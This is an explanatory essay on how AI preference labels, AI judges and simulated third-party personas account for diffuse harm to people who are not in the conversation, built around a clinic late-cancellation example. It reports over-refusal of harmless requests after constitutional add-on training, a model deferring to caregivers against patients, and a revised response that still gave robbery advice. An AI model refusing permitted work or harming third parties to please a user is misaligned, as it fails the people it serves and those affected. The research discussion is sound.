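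The number of askers is a further problem. If 1,000 people at different clinics follow response A, the net loss is 4,000 units, yet each response still gets the label "safe". Labelling each response accurately would be enough if every asker did the same damage. But a clinic might be able to fill three late-cancelled slots a week but not 30, so the harm from each response can depend on how many other people receive the same advice. The rater would then have to judge the effect of everyone following it.

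### Written principles about third parties

A company can also write down what the labels leave out. Anthropic's constitution distinguishes the people Claude acts for from third parties, whose interests Claude should still give weight to. It also lists eight considerations for judging a possible harm, including "the breadth of the harm and how many people are affected". The published instructions to raters contain no similar guidance.

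Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 users sending the same message, because its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". The exercise is mainly about users with different intentions, a few of whom may be dangerous. It also applies to the clinic example, where every user means well and the harm comes from how many of them ask.

Other parts of the document favour the asker. Anthropic generally considers direct harm worse than harm that occurs through someone else's free choice, and here the asker chooses to cancel late. Anthropic also holds Claude's unsolicited advice to a higher standard than help the user has requested. Claude should therefore be more reluctant to suggest response A than to help someone who has already decided to book three clinics. Anthropic deliberately leaves the final balance to Claude's judgement, so the document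 doesn't specify how many slightly longer waits outweigh one earlier appointment.

Fortune (2026) reports that Claude uses principles like these to critique and revise its own responses during training. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, turned the constitution into training data for other companies' models. They had Claude Opus 5 extract principles from it, invent situations that test each principle, and write advice conversations and stories in which an AI system acts on the principles. They filtered the results to about 18,000 documents and used these to train small add-ons for the models.

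A developer could use the same process to produce hundreds of cases like the clinic example, each with a stated number of people affected. This would help only if the model that wrote the cases weighted those numbers properly.

A good principle doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the document. In the CareDistance tests, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 often gave in to caregivers against the patient's interests.

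### Limits on harm to each person

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, build protection for individuals into the training objective. They describe each person's preferences as a list of numbers, θₙ, and the overall effect of the assistant's choices as another list, ψ. Multiplying the lists item by item and adding up the results gives that person's welfare, θₙ·ψ. Zero means that the person does as well as if the assistant chose between responses at random. The developer then solves

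maximise Σ wₙ(θₙ·ψ) subject to θₙ·ψ ≥ bₙ for every person n

The weight wₙ is how much each person counts, and bₙ is the minimum welfare allowed for that person. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the solution is the same as maximising total welfare with extra weight on some people. This extra weight works like the multiplier in *Safe RLHF*, but each person has their own. It is positive only for people who would otherwise fall below their minimum.

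The researchers applied this to the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared AI responses. Some people did worse under standard RLHF than under random choice, and some did even when the researchers maximised total welfare. Floors prevented this, but average welfare fell as the floors rose. The researchers calculated these results from estimated preferences and did not train an assistant this way. They assumed that the developer knows which requests the assistant will receive and that a fixed set of features captures what people care about.

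The floors protect only people whose preferences someone has measured. In this dataset those people are the raters, so the floors would not protect the clinic's patients.

Even if the developer included the patients, the floors would not depend on how many there were. Suppose the clinic request were the only one the assistant ever answered, and the floors ensured that nobody did worse than under random choice. The asker's floor would require the assistant to recommend A at least half the time, and each patient's floor would require at most half. The assistant would therefore have to recommend A exactly half the time, whether there were 5 patients or 500. The number of patients affects only the total that the developer maximises, which already favours B by 4 units without any floors.

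Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a rule that lets people lose something when others gain enough. It uses a number γ, between 0 and 1, for how "public-spirited" people are:

(1 − γ) × personal loss ≤ γ × average gain to everyone

If γ is 0, the rule forbids any change that leaves someone worse off. Suppose the assistant currently recommends A and the developer wants it to recommend B. The asker would lose 1 unit, and the 501 people together would gain 4, or about 0.008 each on average. The rule allows this change only if γ is at least 0.992, which means the asker would have to be almost perfectly public-spirited.

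The answer changes if all 501 people ask the assistant in turn. When everyone follows A, each person loses 4 units overall, so changing the advice to B leaves everybody better off, and the rule allows the change even if γ is 0. When many people will ask for the same advice, a developer may therefore not need the askers to be public-spirited, as long as it counts the effects of all the requests together.

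### Refusals and lectures

Stricter harm labels can also make an assistant less useful. Bai and colleagues warned that too much attention to harm produces "safe" responses that don't address what the person needs. A refusal rarely harms a third party directly, so it will usually have a low harm score. If the multiplier on that score is high, the refusal can rank above useful advice with a slight side effect.

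This caution can affect some people more than others. Chehbouni and colleagues found that the words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in Bai's harmlessness data than in the helpfulness data. When they trained older models on the whole dataset, the models refused harmless questions about some demographic groups more often than about others.

Refusal of harmless requests is still a problem. When Lowet and Kurzeja applied their main add-ons to Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, it refused 10 to 18 percentage points more of the harmless requests in two tests, XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard. Both tests use requests that can look dangerous, so the increase would probably be smaller for everyday requests. Weakening the add-ons reduced the refusals but made the model easier to misuse.

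The clinic figures give a rough idea of how much caution is worthwhile. Replacing A with B saves 4 units. If a needless refusal harms the asker by 1 unit, four such refusals cancel the benefit of one corrected response. Suppose one request in 100 resembles the clinic example. Labels that corrected every one of these cases would still do more harm than good if they also caused needless refusals on more than about 4% of the other requests.

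Anthropic tells Claude that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe. A developer that collects both labels on the same responses can reward response B over a refusal, because B helps the asker and spares the patients. To test whether the labels work, the developer could measure how often the assistant still recommends A when 500 patients would lose, and how often it refuses or lectures when only five would.

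## Can AI judges or third-party personas speak for absent people?

Human raters need time to work out whom a response affects, how many people that includes and how badly they are affected. An AI judge could do this quickly for every response. It could also take on the persona of a third party, such as a patient on a waiting list, and assess the response from that person's position. But language models learn from human writing and often from human ratings, so an AI judge may overlook the same people that human raters do.

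### Do language models favour an identified victim?

*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) reports ten experiments on 16 models from nine companies, with 51,955 usable answers. Most replicated earlier experiments on human donors. In the basic version, a model read that it had earned $5 for a survey and chose how many whole dollars to give to Save the Children. The prompt described either one hungry child, such as Rokia, or food shortages affecting millions of people.

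On average, the models gave $4.06 for the child and $3.79 in response to the statistics, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. That is about twice the human average that Lee and Feeley found for a single identified victim, but the 0.22 figure may be too high. Raiyan's appendix splits the 3,726 answers by temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The difference was 0.24 among the 876 answers at temperature 0 and 0.10 among the 2,850 at temperature 0.7. Weighted by the number of answers, the average is about 0.13.

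Individual models differed much more. The table shows some of them, with a positive effect where the child got more.

| Model | One child | Statistics | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 70B base | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 |
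| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

Some of these figures are uncertain. The breakdown by temperature includes only 35 answers from Kimi K2.5, compared with 130 from most models. GPT-5.2 favoured the child at temperature 0 (an effect of 0.44) and the statistics at 0.7 (−1.57), while GPT-OSS-120B switched in the opposite direction. A company therefore can't tell whether an AI judge has this bias without testing that model at the settings it will use.

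Two versions of Llama 3 70B help test whether ratings cause the bias. The effect was 0.47 in the base model, which has only been pretrained, and 1.38 in the Instruct model, which has had further training, including on human preferences. Raiyan takes this as evidence that preference training amplifies the bias, but concedes that the comparison is only suggestive because the models differ in other parts of their training.

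The dollar amounts weaken the case further. The gap was nearly the same in both models, with the base model giving 86 cents more for the child and the Instruct model 99 cents more. The standardised effect tripled mainly because the Instruct model's answers varied less. However, the Instruct model gave the maximum $5 for the child, so the limit may have hidden a larger gap. The smaller pair, Llama 3 8B, provides no useful comparison because its Instruct version always gave $5 and its base version produced few usable answers.

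### Do models respond to the number of victims?

In another experiment, the models gave $3.60 for one child described in detail and $3.59 for eight, a group-size exponent close to 0. This resembles the insensitivity to group size found in people. But even a donor who counted every child equally would have no clear reason to give more to the group, because $5 buys about the same amount of help in either case.

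Giving also fell as the number of victims rose, from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for three million. Identification may explain part of this drop, because the prompt for a single child included a name and an age, and the example Raiyan prints for a large group includes neither.

Outside donation tasks, the evidence is mixed. *Utility Engineering* (2025) used a logarithmic curve to describe how models value different numbers of lives. On this curve, an increase from 5 lives to 50 adds as much value as an increase from 50 to 500. The paper used the curve to work out how models trade one good against another, so it didn't directly test how the value they assign changes with the number of lives.

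*ManagerBench* (2025) found more sensitivity to numbers when models had to choose between an operational benefit and harm to people. Every model tested became more reluctant to cause harm as the percentage of people harmed increased. This is encouraging because the choice resembles the one between the asker's gain and the patients' loss, although a percentage is easier to notice than a headcount.

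### Which corrections worked?

Raiyan also tried to remove the effect, most successfully by changing how the models reasoned before they answered:

| What the model had to think about | One child | Statistics | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning requested | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| The situation and the effect of the donation, step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| The victims' feelings and suffering | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
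| Lives saved per dollar and total welfare | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

Ordinary step-by-step reasoning nearly tripled the effect. This is surprising because models had already been instructed to consider how many people the money could help and how to use it most effectively. Raiyan suggests that models wrote one sympathetic reason after another for helping the child, but he did not analyse their reasoning to check.

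The utilitarian instruction, the last one in the table, removed the effect while increasing giving in both cases, by 40 cents in response to the statistics and by 15 cents for the child.

Teaching the models about the effect made it stronger. They gave the same amount for the child but 18 cents less in response to the statistics, which widened the gap from 36 to 54 cents. People who had the same lesson gave less to the identified child, so this is the reverse of the human result, although Raiyan calls it a close replication. A summary table in his paper lists the lesson as reducing the effect, which contradicts the detailed results. When asked, the models could describe the effect about 94% of the time, so they did not lack knowledge of it.

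Telling models that favouring identified victims is irrational and that they should put resources where they do the most good also did little to reduce the effect. It was still 0.27, not reliably different from the 0.30 and 0.35 under two descriptions without such advice. The utilitarian instruction may have worked better than this general appeal to reason because it gave the models particular quantities to calculate.

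Raiyan reports that judging both causes side by side roughly halved the effect, from 0.14 to 0.07. The second figure is hard to interpret because it compares the child, Rokia, judged alone with an average from the joint condition. The models still favored Rokia when they saw both causes together. When they had to split $5, they gave her $2.47, gave $1.28 to a general fund for millions of people, and kept the rest.

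### Would an AI judge behave the same way?

Models in these experiments gave away imaginary money, whereas an AI judge compares responses. In nine of the ten experiments, the prompt included an instruction to answer "as a person would". A model trained on text about the famous Rokia study may have imitated a human participant, and might behave differently if instructed to act as a judge.

The clinic example also has no identified individual like Rokia, because the asker and the 500 patients are all anonymous. An AI judge might still favor the asker for other reasons, such as the deference to users that models showed in the CareDistance tests. Raiyan's results on reasoning are more useful here than his estimates of the bias. The reasoning results suggest that a company should tell an AI judge exactly which quantities to estimate and compare, rather than assume that more reasoning will make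 it fairer.

### How would a third-party persona work?

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, built a system that tries to find people whom neither the asker nor the assistant has mentioned. It works in five steps:

1. A model writes a response to a request.
2. A second model, which can be the same one, predicts what could happen if someone followed the advice, then what could happen after that. It labels each event's likelihood and severity as low, medium or high and estimates whether the event would come within days, months or years.
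3. The system ranks the events by likelihood and severity. For the highest-ranked ones, a model lists groups that would be affected, such as small business owners or rural communities.
4. For each selected group, a model describes how the event would affect its members and what would concern them.
5. The system joins these descriptions into one text, adds a summary of the most important events, and asks the first model to revise its response.

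The revised responses can also serve as training data. Sun and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to make a model more likely to write the revised responses without running the simulation each time.

Similar methods already existed. In *Skin-in-the-Game* (2024), a model describes the interests of the people involved from their own viewpoints before making a moral decision. *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (2024) has one model play everyone in a scene, including the user who carries out the advice, and then revise its response based on what happens in the scene.

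The system might predict that response A would lead to unfilled slots and longer waits. A waiting-patient persona would then object, and the model might suggest a cancellation list instead. This could correct the vote of a judge that had overlooked the patients. But the delay must first rank high enough to be selected, and an event that harms each patient by a hundredth of a unit may seem too mild. Severity is supposed to cover an event's consequences for society, so a model could take the number of patients into account. However, the severity label has only three levels, so it can distinguish 5 patients from 500 only crudely.

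### Did the simulations improve responses?

Sun and colleagues compared their revised responses with those from several other methods, using 100 requests from each of three safety tests. GPT-4o judged which response was better. The table shows the results of the comparison with debate, a method in which several copies of a model discuss an answer.

| Model that wrote the responses | Test | Won | Tied | Lost |
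|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | AdvBench | 92% | 6% | 2% |
| Vicuna 13B | SafeRLHF | 76% | 10% | 14% |
| Vicuna 13B | WildGuardMix | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| GPT-4o-mini | AdvBench | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | SafeRLHF | 61% | 21% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildGuardMix | 50% | 11% | 39% |

All these models are now very old, and the Vicuna model was an "uncensored" version, which left a lot of room for improvement. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, also helped it by predicting the consequences. The tests mostly contain requests that are openly harmful or disguise a harmful purpose. If a model gets better at refusing to help frame an innocent person, that is not evidence that it gives better advice about everyday matters such as appointments.

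The team therefore had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 100 more requests that look harmless but could lead to harm that isn't obvious, and people checked them. Sun and colleagues report that the simulation improved models' recognition of such requests by more than 20%. This set is closer to the clinic example, but it tests whether a model notices a risk, not whether it weighs the risk correctly. The people who labelled the requests also first read a model's predictions of long-term consequences, which may have favoured a method that makes the same kind of prediction.

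One case the team describes, based on the Volkswagen emissions scandal with the names removed, does involve a diffuse harm. An engineer asks for software that detects an emissions test and temporarily adjusts the engine to pass it. The model first explained how to do this, then advised against it after the simulation. But the printed feedback concerns investigators, public outcry and trust, and Sun and colleagues describe the improved response as highlighting legal and reputational risks, which fall largely on the company. The excerpt doesn't mention the people who would breathe the extra exhaust.

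The simulation can also fail either in predicting events or in using those predictions to revise the response. Of the errors the team found in predicted events, 71.6% were failures of cause and effect. In another case, the prediction was reasonable but the revision didn't reflect it. A user planning a robbery asked how long an accomplice should wait, and the revised response urged the user to reconsider but still gave advice on the waiting time.

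*Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) addresses the same problem without personas. It found that safety-trained models rely too much on the wording of a request and fail to reason about real consequences. Training them on examples of reasoning about consequences made them harder to misuse while keeping them useful.

### Do personas resemble the people they represent?

A persona can raise a plausible objection that real people might not raise. The largest test of this comes from American rulemaking, where government agencies publish proposed rules and anyone may comment. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) asked five models to comment on 558 proposals, with and without personas for seven groups, including labour unions, industry and individuals. They compared the models' points with those in real comments.

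Using personas raised the share of people's points that GPT-5 also made from 38% to 60%, mostly because models usually wrote three to six times as many points with personas. Only about a fifth of GPT-5's points matched a human one in either case. A long list with many irrelevant entries may be acceptable to a company that wants to avoid overlooking anyone, but it is much less suitable as a measure of what people care about or how strongly.

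The models also opposed proposals outright less often than real commenters did (5% of points, compared with about 30%). GPT-5-mini argued from personal experience in 0.8% of its points, compared with 5.8% of people's. An AI persona of a waiting patient may therefore suggest a small change to response A when real patients would object to it altogether.

When a model and a real commenter addressed the same point, most models agreed least often with labour unions. Personas barely changed GPT-5-mini's rate of agreement with unions, which was 48% without personas and 47% with them, but raised Llama 3.3 70B's from 26% to at least 44%. Spangher and colleagues note that other human commenters also disagree with unions fairly often, though less than the models do.

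Studies of opinion surveys have found similar weaknesses. *Population Fidelity* (2026) summarises research in which simulated respondents came close to a population's average answers but missed much of the variation within it and flattened the views of smaller groups. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) cites earlier findings that adding demographic details to a prompt doesn't consistently bring answers closer to the real group's and can make them worse.

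A language model can contain some information about how groups' opinions differ and still fail to use it when answering as a member of one. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found places inside a model where the arrangement of demographic groups partly mirrored real differences in the groups' opinions. Yet replacing one identity with another in the prompt moved the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error, and the movement was not towards the new group's real answers.

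Accuracy also varies between groups in ways that are hard to predict. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), the self-descriptions generated for nonbinary, Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas were less varied and more stereotyped than those for other personas. But on survey questions about opinions, Black personas' answers were the closest to real answers and White personas' were the furthest. A company using personas would have to check each one against the people it represents.

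*Disability Across Cultures* (Phutane and Vashistha, 2025) gives the most direct comparison between AI personas' judgements of harm and those of the people they represent. The study had eight models playing a disabled person, and 175 disabled people in the United States and India, rate social media comments from 0 to 10 for prejudice against disabled people. For comments classed as prejudiced, American participants gave an average of 6.5 and Indian participants 7.0. The four American models gave between 7.6 and 9.3, so they overstated the harm. Two of the four Indian models came close to the Indian average, and the other two gave 4.0 and 6.4.

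The pattern reversed for comments classed as harmless. Disabled people rated these 1.1 on average in the United States and 2.4 in India, but three of the four American models rated them below 0.9. There were only 15 such comments, and the models are old. Still, a persona that overrates obvious harm and underrates slight harm would be a poor representative for people who each wait a little longer.

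### Could affected people do the rating?

A company could instead recruit people from the affected group, who know things that a general rater or a persona may miss. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) describes how Microsoft did this for disability. More than 100 disabled people took part in workshops that helped define 12 kinds of harm. Four raters with experience of disability then judged 525 responses from three models.

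Many of the harmful responses in DisaBench would pass an ordinary safety test. One told a blind person to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done. About 14% of responses to well-meaning requests were harmful. In most of these examples, the person harmed is the one who made the request, so DisaBench is better evidence for the value of relevant experience than for how to protect third parties.

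Affected people also disagree with one another. Two raters judged each response, and they disagreed about 27% of the time. Their average kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.31. When judging the requests, each rater gave the highest harm ratings to categories related to their own disability. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' study of 150 requests, experience of online abuse was among the strongest predictors of higher harm ratings.

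Such disagreement may be informative. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that a majority vote can erase the views of the people most exposed to a harm. For example, a delay might harm patients with urgent conditions much more than others on the waiting list, most of whom might not realise it.

Asking ordinary raters to imagine other people's reactions is a weaker substitute. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, most raters thought an image would harm others more than it harmed them. The gap between the two scores was nearly a third as large among Black raters as among White raters. *Just a strange pic* concludes that raters had different ideas of who the "others" were, so a company that asks about third parties should specify which people it means.

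Recruiting affected people for every kind of request would be slow and expensive. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) instead used ratings of 234 scenarios from members of the public to align a model that could then rate many more. Between six and seven people rated each scenario for severity, magnitude and plausibility. Patients could similarly rate a few hundred kinds of delay, which would at least tie an AI judge's estimates to real people's experience. *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) used only invented stakeholders to judge risks from different positions, and acknowledges that they may miss the complexity of real situations.

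### How much should each persona count?

Adding a perfectly accurate persona for absent people can leave an AI judge's verdict unchanged. Suppose response A gives the asker persona a gain of 1 unit and a waiting-patient persona a loss of 0.01. If the judge adds these up, A has a net gain of 0.99. The result is the same whether the patient persona represents 5 people or 500, because the sum counts the loss only once.

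The solution is to multiply each persona's gain or loss by the number of people it stands for. Sun and colleagues' system doesn't do this. It passes each group's description to the model as text, so a group of 500 can get the same space as a group of five. Spangher and colleagues also pooled their seven personas with equal weight. Equal weighting makes sense for testing which arguments models can produce, but not for making a decision about total harm.

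A vivid persona creates the opposite problem. If it describes a frightened patient whose cancer scan is delayed by a week, and the judge counts this as a loss of 2 units, the judge will reject A even if only five patients lose a hundredth of a unit each. The table shows the net benefit of A for different ways of handling the patient's report. The right choice is A if 5 patients are affected and B if 500 are.

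| How the judge treats the report | 5 patients | 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Counts a loss of 0.01 once | +0.99 | +0.99 |
| Multiplies 0.01 by the number of patients | +0.95 | −4 |
| Counts a vivid loss of 2 once | −1 | −1 |
| Multiplies a loss exaggerated to 0.1 | +0.5 | −49 |

The vivid persona leads to the right choice for 500 patients only by luck. The tenfold exaggeration leads to the right choice in both columns, but it would make the judge switch from A to B at 10 patients instead of 100. Multiplication makes accuracy more important because it also multiplies any error in the persona's report.

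It also matters which patient the persona represents. The average loss of 0.01 could mean that everybody waits slightly longer, or that five patients lose a full unit each and the other 495 lose nothing. In the second case, a persona representing a typical patient would report no loss, so the judge would calculate a total of zero. The judge needs the average loss across all patients, including the few who suffer badly. Simulated groups that lack real variation could miss those few.

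Another way to account for numbers is to give larger groups more personas. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that simulates many individuals and consults a few of them for each request. The paper's selection rule gives groups with shared views places roughly in proportion to their size. With 10 places for the 501 people in the clinic example, each place represents slightly more than 50 people, so 500 like-minded patients are entitled to nine.

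Allocating places proportionally still doesn't settle the choice between A and B. If the asker gets one of the ten places and the judge adds up the reports, A wins by 1 − 0.09, or 0.91, because the sum counts each place equally, even though the asker's place represents one person and each patient's place represents more than 55. If the ten vote instead, B wins nine to one. But five patients and an asker would also vote five to one for B, although A does more good in that case. Counting votes doesn't measure how much each person loses. A company that recruited real patients and asked each which response was better for them would have the same problem.

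Kraiczy and colleagues designed their rule to represent viewpoints in an answer and left open how to combine them, so it was not meant to solve this problem. Their guarantee also weakens as the simulations become less faithful to real people. In their experiments on political questions and personal advice, they could check only whether the chosen personas represented the other simulations. The system also has to identify the right population first. If it simulates a cross-section of the asker's country, few or none of those people may be waiting for an appointment.

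The judge also needs a source for the number of patients. A persona can describe what a delay is like, but it has no special information about how many others are waiting or how often clinics fill late cancellations. Appointment records from real clinics would be a better source.
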